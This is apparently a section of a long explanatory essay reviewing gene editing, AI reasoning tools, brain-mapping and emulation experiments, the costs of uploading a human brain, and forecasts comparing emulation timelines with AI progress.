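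Researchers have also edited genes in the brains of mice. Harvard's *New research* (2025) describes prime-editing treatments for five mutations, all in one gene, that cause a severe childhood brain disease. A scientist at The Jackson Laboratory, which took part, called the editing efficiency in the brain "really quite remarkable". But the researchers treated newborn mice, used a virus, and repaired a single broken gene in each animal. GeneSmith and kman would need hundreds of edits in the same cell. In 2023 they cited a paper that reported 31 simultaneous edits with base editors and 3 with prime editors, in an unusually easy-to-edit laboratory cell line. Another paper they cited reported 8 prime edits in wheat. They also knew of a student who had made several thousand edits in one cell, but only by targeting a gene with several thousand copies.

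Gene editing may carry added risks in neurons, because an editor that stays active longer has more time to change the wrong DNA letters. *The Genome Editing Playbook Is Different in Neurons*, from Gladstone Institutes, reports that the original CRISPR protein kept editing for as long as a month in neurons, compared with a few days in dividing cells.

GeneSmith and kman gave themselves a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years, by the end of 2028. They planned to work up from cells to mice, cows and chimpanzees, then try to treat a human brain disease before attempting enhancement. By 2025 they were writing about editing embryos instead. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, Benson-Tilsen was still looking for someone who could solve the delivery problem.

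Another possible target in adults is the branching of neurons. *Overview of (Some) Biotech-Based Adult Intelligence Amplification Approaches* (2025) discusses research on brain-surgery patients in which differences in the branches of certain neurons explained about 25% of the variation in IQ. A drug that made neurons grow more branches might therefore raise intelligence, but the branches could be a result of whatever made those people clever, and uncontrolled growth could cause seizures or tumours. According to the overview, nobody has a robust estimate of how much any of the methods it covers would raise IQ.

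### Whether a weak method could become a strong one

Some advocates of strong enhancement argue against starting with small gains, though that seems sensible because small gains should be easier. They think the hard part is finding any method that raises general intelligence, and that anyone who had one could probably develop it until it had a large effect. If a method can't be made stronger, they suspect it only improves alertness or mood, or corrects a deficit.

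They also argue that large gains are worth far more than small ones. If 10% of the population gained half a standard deviation, the number of people with an IQ of at least 160 would rise by about 60%. If 1% gained three standard deviations, that number would be about 50 times as large as it is now.

The trials support part of this argument. A higher dose of a stimulant eventually makes thinking worse, and a person who is already well rested gains little from more sleep. Schooling fits the argument less well. It raises scores by a few points a year, but nobody thinks that thirty more years would add 100 points. Advocates can reply that schooling doesn't raise general intelligence, but if they say this about every method that stops working, their claim becomes true by definition.

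The argument is stronger for genetic methods, because they can act on thousands of variants separately. If ten edits to an adult brain produced a small, real gain, there would be good reason to expect a larger gain from a hundred. A drug that acts on one or two chemical systems offers no similar way to build on a small gain.

Weak methods are also harder to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3 IQ points, a simple trial needs about 400 people in each group, compared with about 17 for a gain of 15 points. So a method that strongly enhanced most adults should be obvious in a very small trial, and none of the drug, stimulation or training studies has shown a gain close to that size.

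### People with AI tools

A person with a good AI model can already do things no unaided person can, such as checking a thousand papers in an afternoon. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* encourages developers to build tools that help individuals and groups reason, not only agents that do the work for them. For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the ability is in the person's head or in the computer.

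But people can get better results with a tool without thinking better themselves. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one. After the researchers took the chatbot away, these students did 17% worse on the exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm, but it didn't raise exam scores.

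The difference matters to the enhancement-first plan because its advocates want people who can judge an AI's work for themselves. A researcher who asks an AI whether a safety argument is sound is relying on that AI's judgement. Some software, such as a proof checker, avoids this problem by following fixed rules that people can inspect. But a proof checker can only confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and a human still has to decide whether those assumptions describe the AI that someone is about to build.

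## What brain-mapping and emulation experiments show

Uploading would require copying a brain accurately enough that the copy works, rather than improving a living one. Nobody has yet made such a copy for any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. But neuroscientists have mapped several small brains and run partial models of them, and these experiments show which parts of the job are achievable.

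In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, when the idea was still largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the progress since then. Two of its five authors, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, helped build models that it discusses.

### A map, recordings and a running model

An emulation needs a map of the brain's structure. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons. In a step called proofreading, people correct its mistakes, such as one neuron broken into pieces or two joined into one.

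The map shows which neurons connect but not how they behave, so researchers also need recordings of a living brain's activity. In calcium imaging, the usual method for large numbers of cells, they alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film the neurons through a microscope. The glow changes too slowly to show every spike, the brief electrical pulse with which most neurons signal. Electrodes can record each spike, but only from hundreds or a few thousand cells at a time.

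Finally, someone has to turn the map and the recordings into a model that runs. One of the simplest equations for a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, is:

**τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I**

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its voltage at rest, and I is the current arriving from other neurons. Incoming current raises the voltage, which then leaks back towards rest. R determines how far a given current raises the voltage, and τ determines how slowly the voltage changes. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The map helps modellers calculate I, because it shows which neurons send current to which. It doesn't directly provide τ, R or the threshold, so modellers have to get these from recordings or guess them.

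Sandberg and Bostrom counted a model as an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour for the same internal reasons as the original. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or say that it didn't.

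They also list what a model would need to even be a candidate: a complete and verified connectome, many types of cell, the chemical systems that adjust whole groups of neurons, and connections that grow, change and disappear. No existing model has all of these, and one that did might still be inaccurate.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map | Most neurons recorded at once | What the models cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
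| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system | About half | Crawling |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain, proofreading unfinished | About 80,000 | Single circuits, or activity over short periods |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Most of the brain, but usually without separating the cells | Whole brain, tested mainly on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex (0.2% of the brain) | About 1 million | Parts of the cortex |
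| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex (0.00007% of the brain) | Hundreds | Whole brain, with guessed wiring |

A lack of computing power doesn't explain why the small animals still haven't been emulated. According to Schons (2026) in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than enough for a worm. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier.

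### The worm

In 1986 John White and colleagues published the first map of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They worked on it for some 15 years and spent much of that time tracing neurons in coloured pen on printed photographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to the next. Their map combined slices from several worms, but researchers have since mapped about ten worms individually.

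Forty years later there is still no worm emulation, as critics of brain emulation often point out. Schons replies that researchers have never had the data to build one. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and bends its body into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings cover about half the neurons for a few minutes.

The worm's wiring diagram also leaves out much of the signalling between its neurons. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while filming the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

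BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of the most complete worm models. It has 136 neurons, each divided into tiny segments, and a simulated body with 96 muscles. It builds on OpenWorm, begun in 2011, whose neurons could move a simulated body but received no feedback from it. In BAAIWorm, the neurons respond to changes in what the body senses as it moves through a simulated fluid. The simulated worm zigzagged towards an attractive chemical much as real worms do.

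Zhao and colleagues compared five of their model neurons with electrical recordings from real ones. They also adjusted the synapses until the model neurons tended to be active in the same combinations as in calcium recordings, so the close match to those recordings is partly a result of the fitting. When they removed connections from the model, it moved forward less well, which suggests that the wiring contributed to its movement.

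The model includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one of its behaviours. A real worm also sleeps, searches for food when its supply disappears, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. The modellers also did not keep strictly to what biologists know about which synapses excite and which inhibit, so the simulated worm may move correctly through different mechanisms from the real one.

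Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from its earlier activity, without modeling the underlying biology. With recordings from 284 worms, they could predict about 20 steps ahead, each lasting around 0.7 seconds. If their predictions kept improving with more data at the same rate, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

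The worm is good evidence that a map alone isn't enough to build an emulation. It is weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, partly because the worm is unusual in how few of its neurons fire spikes and how heavily it relies on signals that don't pass through synapses.

### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and the proofreading took about 33 person-years. Another team has since released a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons.

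Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the FlyWire map to simulate about 127,000 neurons with leaky integrate-and-fire equations. They classified each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory from predictions of which chemical it releases, and based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. They adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

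The researchers then activated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions, 91% were right. The model also led them to discover that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. This accuracy is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that the wiring alone determines much of what a simple circuit does.

However, most of the tests involved feeding and antenna cleaning, whose circuits biologists already understood well. The model's neurons are silent until someone activates them, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. The model also has no gap junctions, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation, although in a real brain they can change how whole circuits behave.

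Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used the wiring of part of the fly's visual system to build a model network of about 45,000 neurons. They estimated the values that the wiring didn't provide by training the network to detect movement in film scenes. Its neurons came to respond most strongly to particular directions of movement, as the corresponding neurons in a real fly do. The model did much worse when the researchers altered the wiring or changed which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory.

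So modellers can sometimes make up for missing recordings if they know what a circuit is for. This would be much harder in a human brain, because nobody can state the purpose of most of its circuits precisely enough to train a model on it.

Other teams have built simulated bodies for flies. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments and can walk, groom itself, and follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. A model by Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) can also fly and make rapid turns. These lifelike movements come from fairly simple controllers or trained artificial networks, not from a copy of a fly's brain. The NeuroMechFly team did, however, connect the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues to its simulated body for a task in which one simulated fly follows another.

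In 2026 some people claimed that a fly emulation was already running in a virtual body. Such claims need careful checking, because anyone can now connect a brain model to a ready-made body. If the brain model sent only a signal such as "walk" or "turn left", and a trained program controlled the six legs, the fly on the screen would walk convincingly even if most of the brain model were wrong.

A better test would be to silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies, and see whether both lose the same abilities. The model would have to pass this test for many behaviours, including some its builders hadn't used to adjust it. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, where one of the 2025 report's authors works, still estimated that a full fly emulation was three to eight years away.

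### The larval zebrafish

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons. Its head is transparent, so its brain is much easier to film than an adult fly's, which is full of tiny air tubes that scatter light. The larva also breathes through its skin for about the first two weeks, so researchers can hold its head still in a gel, without drugs, and leave its tail free to move.

For ZAPBench, researchers filmed more than 70,000 neurons in one larval fish for about two hours while it responded to flashes and moving patterns. They then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope and expected to finish its wiring diagram in 2026. Datasets that combine structure and activity from the same animal are extremely rare. This one will let modellers check whether the wiring helps predict what each neuron did.

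ZAPBench is also a contest in which models predict the next 30 seconds of a fish's brain activity from up to 10 seconds of recording. Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly on video of the activity, without using a map of the brain's wiring. When they showed the fish something that wasn't in the training data, the model predicted the next moment more accurately than later ones. Training it on two other fish didn't improve its predictions. This was one attempt on a new test, but it should worry anyone who hopes to fill the gaps in one person's brain with data from other people.

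The researchers filmed the fish's brain about once a second, roughly a hundred times too slowly to follow its fastest neurons. A newer method, voltage imaging, shows the electrical signals directly. In one larva, it recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times a second.

Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) built a model from the wiring of one small part of a single fish's brain, about 3,000 neurons involved in controlling the eyes. With very simple equations, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. But the prediction was about groups, and an emulation of an individual would have to predict the activity of single cells accurately.

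### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

Before the MICrONS researchers cut up their cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, they filmed about 75,000 of its neurons in the living animal for nearly 19 hours over six days. The sample contains an estimated 120,000 neurons, and software has identified 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Most of the map still hasn't been proofread, because checking just the nearby branches of one cortical neuron's axon can take 40 hours.

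Wang and colleagues (2025) used 900 minutes of similar recordings to train an artificial network that predicts how neurons in the mouse's visual cortex respond to videos. It also predicted responses to new videos, and its artificial neurons responded most strongly to the same angles and positions as the real ones. But the network doesn't use the brain's wiring, so it is a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, much like the chatbot trained on a diary.

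Modellers without a large map had to guess the wiring. The Blue Brain Project built a model of rat cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its modellers placed simulated neurons in space, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the averages matched real tissue. The model's activity resembled recordings from real animals. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that its wiring was realistic only in a statistical sense.

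A match with recordings can also be misleading, because different settings of a model can produce similar activity. Researchers at the Allen Institute built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons, 52,000 of them simulated in detail, and tuned it until its neurons fired at realistic rates. A later study found that the pattern of electrical currents across the model's layers was wrong. To correct it, modellers had to change connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

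No technology now in sight will give modellers complete recordings of a mouse brain's activity. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that, for mice and larger animals, researchers will have to infer what most neurons do from their structure and the molecules they contain. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

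### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped about a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy. The sample was about one part in 1.4 million of a human brain, and the images of it fill 1.4 petabytes. Software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Experts had proofread 104 neurons when the team first released the map, spending more than three and a half hours on each.

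The mapping method works on human tissue, which is encouraging for emulation, but a person's brain activity is much harder to record than a mouse's. Calcium imaging depends on altering the subject's genes, so researchers can't use it on people. Instead, they have inserted fine electrode probes during brain surgery and recorded up to about 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible.

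A human emulation would therefore rely on inference from dead tissue even more than a mouse emulation would. Modellers also can't assume that rules learned from mice will apply to people. One study found that neurons in macaque monkeys receive two to five times fewer synapses than the same kinds of neurons in mice.

### Frozen emulations and the missing update rules

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and built an accurate model of someone's brain as it was when preserved, but with every connection fixed. This frozen emulation would be like the copy described earlier, which recognises its family but can't learn anything new. It would be worse off than most people with severe amnesia, who can often still learn new skills through practice.

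The fly model by Shiu and colleagues is frozen in this way. If you activated its sugar neurons a thousand times, it would respond the same way every time. A living fly gets used to a repeated stimulus, and a male whose courtship fails remembers the rejection.

For an emulation to learn, modellers would need the rules by which synapses change. A well-known candidate is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If one neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before another, the synapse from the first to the second gets stronger, and if it fires just afterwards, the synapse gets weaker. This makes sense because a neuron that fires first may have helped cause the second to fire. But real synapses also respond to how often neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts, and simple versions of the rule predict these effects incorrectly. Modellers would also need rules for how neurons grow new connections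 and lose old ones.

The update rules are probably the largest gap in the science behind the enhancement-first plan. Researchers can map connections, though slowly, and can film most of the neurons in a small fish. Nobody has measured the update rules across a whole brain, even a worm's. An upload with slightly wrong rules could learn, but learning might gradually change its character.

The rules are hard to measure because they describe how synapses change, so researchers need to see the same synapse at least twice. An electron microscope shows synapses in enough detail, but only after the animal is dead and researchers have cut up its brain, so it captures each synapse at only one moment. Scanning more brains provides more images, but each brain has different synapses.

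Researchers could compare trained animals with untrained ones, but differences between individuals make this difficult. Up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. If training changed 1% of the connections, a comparison of two worms would not show which differences came from training. Comparing more worms would help, and Zanichelli and colleagues suggest mapping a hundred to measure how much they vary. Mice would be harder to study because their brains are far larger and their experiences shape their wiring.

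Watching a living brain avoids this problem, but long-term changes take hours or days and depend on chains of chemical reactions that are difficult to follow in living tissue. In every animal, even the longest recordings last less than a hundredth of its lifespan.

A map can at least show how strong a synapse is now. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of living mouse cortex, then examined them with an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. This would help someone build a frozen emulation. But a synapse's size doesn't show how much it would grow with further learning, and two synapses of the same size might contain different proteins and change by different amounts.

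Expansion microscopy might eventually help with this. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show details as small as synapses. They also use dyes to mark particular proteins, and one team has marked more than 20 in the same piece of mouse brain. If experiments on living fish or flies showed which proteins go with which kinds of change, researchers might be able to infer the update rules from a dead brain. Schons considers the easier task of inferring activity from dead tissue speculative and surprisingly underexplored, so inferring the rules of learning is even more speculative.

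### Why 86 billion neurons are not a person

In 2024 Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China published a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors and was up to about 120 times slower than a real brain, so simulating five minutes of brain activity could take around ten hours.

Nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain, so the researchers estimated one from scans. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of one author's brain showed roughly how many neurons were in each cube of tissue three millimetres across, about two million on average. A related method showed which cubes were likely to have fibres running between them. The scans can't show which individual neurons connect, so the researchers filled in those connections statistically. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, five to ten times fewer than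 a real one has.

The researchers then adjusted the model until its activity resembled MRI recordings of blood flow in the brain during a task with pictures. Across the cortex, the simulated and real signals had a correlation of 0.75. After further training, the model predicted how people would rate the emotional content of the pictures, with a correlation of 0.66 between predicted and actual ratings. The results are interesting, but the researchers had tuned the model to match the same kind of data, and blood flow reflects the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons.

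The simulation does not contain the mind of the author whose brain was scanned. If his memories depend on which particular neurons connect and how strongly, the scans captured almost none of the information needed to reproduce them. Similarly, a model of a city built from its population density and the traffic between districts might reproduce rush hour very well, but its simulated residents would not correspond to real people.

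The experiment does show that computers can handle this number of simplified neurons, which was its main purpose. An earlier Japanese simulation of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, had 68 billion neurons and ran 578 times slower than real time. Simulating detailed neurons and realistic numbers of synapses would take much more computing power.

### From a fly to a human

If someone built a fly emulation that walked, courted and learned like a real fly, and that went wrong in the same ways when experimenters silenced particular neurons, it would show that people can copy a whole brain and make it work. It would also help researchers settle which details matter, because they could remove the gap junctions or the hormones, or swap detailed neurons for simple ones, and see which behaviours failed. If simple neurons were enough, a human emulation would need far less data and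 computing power than many people fear, provided human neurons worked in a similar way.

Flies could provide a first test of whether an emulation preserves an individual. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right, that last for days. Experimenters could record one fly's habits, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation turns the same way. If this worked for many flies, it would be good evidence that a scan can capture some of what makes one animal different from another. These habits are much simpler than childhood memories or concern for other people, though.

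The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, and it is also much harder to experiment on. Fly researchers can silence almost any type of neuron, repeat an experiment on thousands of animals, and use the results to correct their model, which nobody could do with people. Successfully emulating a mouse brain would be much better evidence about humans than emulating a fly's, because researchers would already have had to infer most of the brain's activity from dead tissue.

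A fly emulation is also easier to test than a human one. Biologists know what a fly does when it tastes sugar, and they can compare the emulation with as many real flies as they like. An emulated mathematician might pass every memory test and still have slightly worse judgement than the original, and no standard experiment would reveal this.

Schons expects the first human emulations to lack any individual's memories and personality, because they will have to combine data from many brains to get enough. Such a composite might be able to reason, but, like a partial brain emulation, it would have no known character for the plan's supporters to rely on.

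## Cost estimates, forecasts and the race with AI

No one has uploaded a human brain, so people estimate the cost by extrapolating from work on flies, mice and small samples of human tissue. Their estimates for scanning one brain range from about $3 billion to more than $100 billion. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so cost alone wouldn't rule out uploading. But there might not be enough time, because in most forecasts human-level AI arrives well before the first copy of a human brain.

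### Scanning one brain

Electron microscopy is the best-tested method for scanning a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that about 30,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in ten years, a total of 300,000 microscope-years. A sceptical memo posted online in 2026 extrapolates from a mouse brain, which would take 20 microscopes about four years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

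The two figures are close but not independent, because the memo relies mainly on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. The memo's author also used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 for much of the arithmetic and left most of the appendices, which contain detailed cost calculations, to Claude. All the memo's figures below are rough.

After a brain is scanned, its neurons have to be traced. In the human sample described earlier, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for about 150 million people. Work on that scale has to be automated, and the software is improving fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected proofreading a mouse brain to cost $7–21 billion, compared with $200–300 million for the images. Schons now thinks about five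 years and $100 million might be enough for the whole mouse map. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google program that reduces human proofreading about eightyfold.

Schons extrapolates from the mouse and estimates that, at current equipment prices, the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. To make a human map for $1 billion, researchers would have to bring the cost down to about one cent per neuron. Recent work on small animals has cost about $100 per neuron.

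Expansion microscopy, which needs only light microscopes, could be much cheaper. The most advanced published version imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. Another type of light microscope collects data 56 times faster, though not yet in enough detail to trace every neuron. If engineers can combine the detail of one with the speed of the other, as the memo assumes, the scan would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion.

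Technicians would first cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks. Each block would need 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling, which adds up to a year's work for 900 to 1,500 people. The memo's author expects total staff, including the people building microscopes, to peak at 1,500 to 4,000. Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on brain emulation.

### Running the copy

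A straightforward simulation of the brain would update every synapse 10,000 times a second and would need 400,000 to a million AI graphics processors. Most of those updates would be pointless because most neurons fire only a few times a second. If the program updated a synapse only when a signal arrived, memory would become the limit. The brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and at around 20 bytes each they would fill 3.5 petabytes. An H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them would take about 40,000 chips.

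The memo's estimate of 20,000 chips assumes that modellers can leave out many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in this kind of simulation. At $2 per chip per hour, running one upload would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, but for the simplest possible model neurons, and he expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data.

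The upload would not think very fast either. All the chips have to finish each step before any can start the next, and each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity. They would therefore have 20 microseconds per step at five times human speed, and 10 microseconds at ten times. But each chip would handle about 4.3 million neurons, whose calculations alone take about 11 microseconds, so the memo puts the limit at around five times human speed.

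This is a serious problem for Arbital's example of fifty researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed. At five times normal speed, a century of thought would take them twenty years instead of four days. The fifty would occupy a million chips and cost $2 million an hour, or about $350 billion over the twenty years. A million chips would be about 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027, according to the forecast used in the memo. Inspectors enforcing a moratorium would also be looking for buildings with that many AI chips.

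Better hardware or simpler models could change these figures a lot. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching the brain's useful work might take about a thousandth of the computation that a detailed simulation needs. Engineers could also design chips for brain models, or train a smaller network to imitate an upload. But modellers would have to know which details they could drop without changing the person, and they could hardly test this until they had a detailed copy for comparison.

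The memo concludes that uploads could never compete with AI. An hour of an upload's thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on its speed, compared with about $200 for a senior professional, and the 20,000 chips needed to run one upload could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Under a moratorium, the comparison with AI would matter little because nobody would be allowed to use the AI, but a laboratory could still employ nearly 900 senior researchers for the price of one upload. Uploading would be worth the money only if it led to something those researchers couldn't provide, such as a mind that scientists could then improve.

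### davidad's crash programme

The most ambitious timetable comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. In a 2023 talk, he presented a plan that he called the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), he discusses the plan in writing with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the forum member who organised the discussion.

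Under the plan, technicians would expand a preserved brain and scan it with an enormous number of microscopes. Meanwhile, researchers would grow small pieces of human brain tissue, called organoids, film their activity, and scan them. They would train a program to predict the activity from the scans, then apply it to the scan of the whole brain.

The discussion includes this estimate of the cost:

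1. The central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding it elevenfold in each direction gives 1.9 cubic metres.
2. A microscope covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so the job takes 190 trillion microscope-seconds.
3. Ten years is about 300 million seconds, so it takes about 600,000 microscopes.
4. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

At one per square metre, the microscopes would fill a floor about 780 metres on each side, roughly the size of Tesla's factory in Nevada. The estimate is six million microscope-years, nearly 400 times the figure in the 2026 memo, though both describe expansion microscopy. They differ mainly in the microscope speed they assume, which shows how little anyone knows about the real cost.

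A synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, might scan the expanded brain for much less. X-rays pass through thick tissue, so 300 synchrotron beamlines at $10 million each could finish the scan in ten years for $3 billion, if engineers made them ten times faster. But X-ray imaging can distinguish very few chemical labels, so this cheaper method would work only if researchers could infer the proteins at a synapse from its size and shape.

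davidad thought those proteins were the likeliest obstacle. Neurons use many kinds of protein in their membranes to turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and he was about 70% confident that they would cause trouble. Another participant worried more about the research process. If a simulation disagreed with the real tissue, the fault might be in the scan, the program or the experiment, or the scan might have missed something that nobody knew was important. Researchers could adjust the simulation until it fitted and never find out.

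Several readers objected that the plan left out learning. One suggested copying a mathematics prodigy just before an exam, with all the synapses unable to change, to see whether the copy would pass. Another replied that the copy might pass, but that the prodigy had done most of the hard thinking during months of practice, and an upload that could not do the same would never produce original research. davidad agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He also didn't think even uploads with working memories would save the world, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing the idea.

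### What the forecasters expect

Assuming ordinary funding and steady progress, Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that worked, he would expect a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human figure is lower than his own estimate for mapping a human brain at today's prices, so he must be counting on prices to fall. He allows that costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take an extra 20 to 50 years, which could delay it until the 2090s.

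Neuroscientists as a group expect a longer wait. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. The survey asked for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human.

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
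|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are median answers, and respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125. Different definitions explain some of the gap between the survey and Schons. The survey asked about a copy that behaved indistinguishably from the particular brain it came from, while Schons's human emulation would combine data from many people.

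Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked whether a perfectly preserved brain would contain enough information to build such a copy. The median answer was 40%, rising to 62% if researchers could record the brain's activity before death. They also asked an easier question, whether anyone could ever read even some memories from a preserved brain. Answers clustered near 10% and 75%, so relatively few respondents gave an answer close to the median of 41%.

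Only 7% of the invited computational neuroscientists and 12% of the invited memory specialists replied. The invitation didn't mention emulation, which should have limited the number of enthusiasts who replied because of the topic. Expertise on the brain also doesn't make someone good at predicting technology a century ahead. The survey is useful mainly as evidence that Schons's dates are optimistic by the standards of his field.

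### Which comes first

Forecasts for AI also vary widely, but most are much earlier. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is partly advertising, but independent forecasters have similar expectations. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, based on predictions from about 1,900 people.

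The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In spring 2026 the best measured system could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. If the trend continued, that length would reach roughly 100 hours after one year and 650 to 1,000 hours, or four to six months of full-time work, after two. METR, which makes these measurements, considers them unreliable above 16 hours.

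The slowest serious forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, and it has said recent test results suggest its experts are substantially underestimating progress.

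| Route or milestone | Earliest plausible date | What the date assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher | 2028 | OpenAI meets its own target |
| Fly or fish emulation | 2029–2034 | Schons's estimate, with about $100 million |
| General AI | 2032 | Metaculus forecast |
| Mouse emulation | 2030s | Schons's estimate, if the smaller animals work |
| Upload of a particular person, probably unable to learn | Before 2040 | davidad's plan, with unlimited funding |
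| Human emulation that isn't a copy of anyone | Late 2040s | Schons's optimistic estimate |
| Slightly smarter researchers from embryo selection | Early 2050s | Children born now, who start research at about 25 |
| First strongly enhanced researchers | About 2060 | First birth in 2035 |
| Upload of a particular person, on the survey's definition | 2075 | Neuroscientists' 10% date |
| Large group of strongly enhanced researchers | About 2080 | First births in 2035, then twenty years of safety checks |
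| Strong enhancement of adults by gene editing | No credible date | Nobody can yet get an editor into most of the brain |

Without a halt to AI development, enhancement would come first only if the slowest AI forecasts and the fastest biological ones were both right. But slow AI progress makes the fastest biological forecasts less likely to be right, because neuroscientists and geneticists would get less help from AI. Faster progress would help them more, but the dangerous systems would also arrive sooner.

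### Why AGI would still need a year

The memo concludes that even with a superintelligent AI doing all the thinking, the first human emulation would take about a year or more. Six months would be possible only if everything worked the first time and someone spent about $10 billion on equipment. These estimates address an argument that advocates of the AI-assisted version might make, that a powerful task AI would make the dates above irrelevant.

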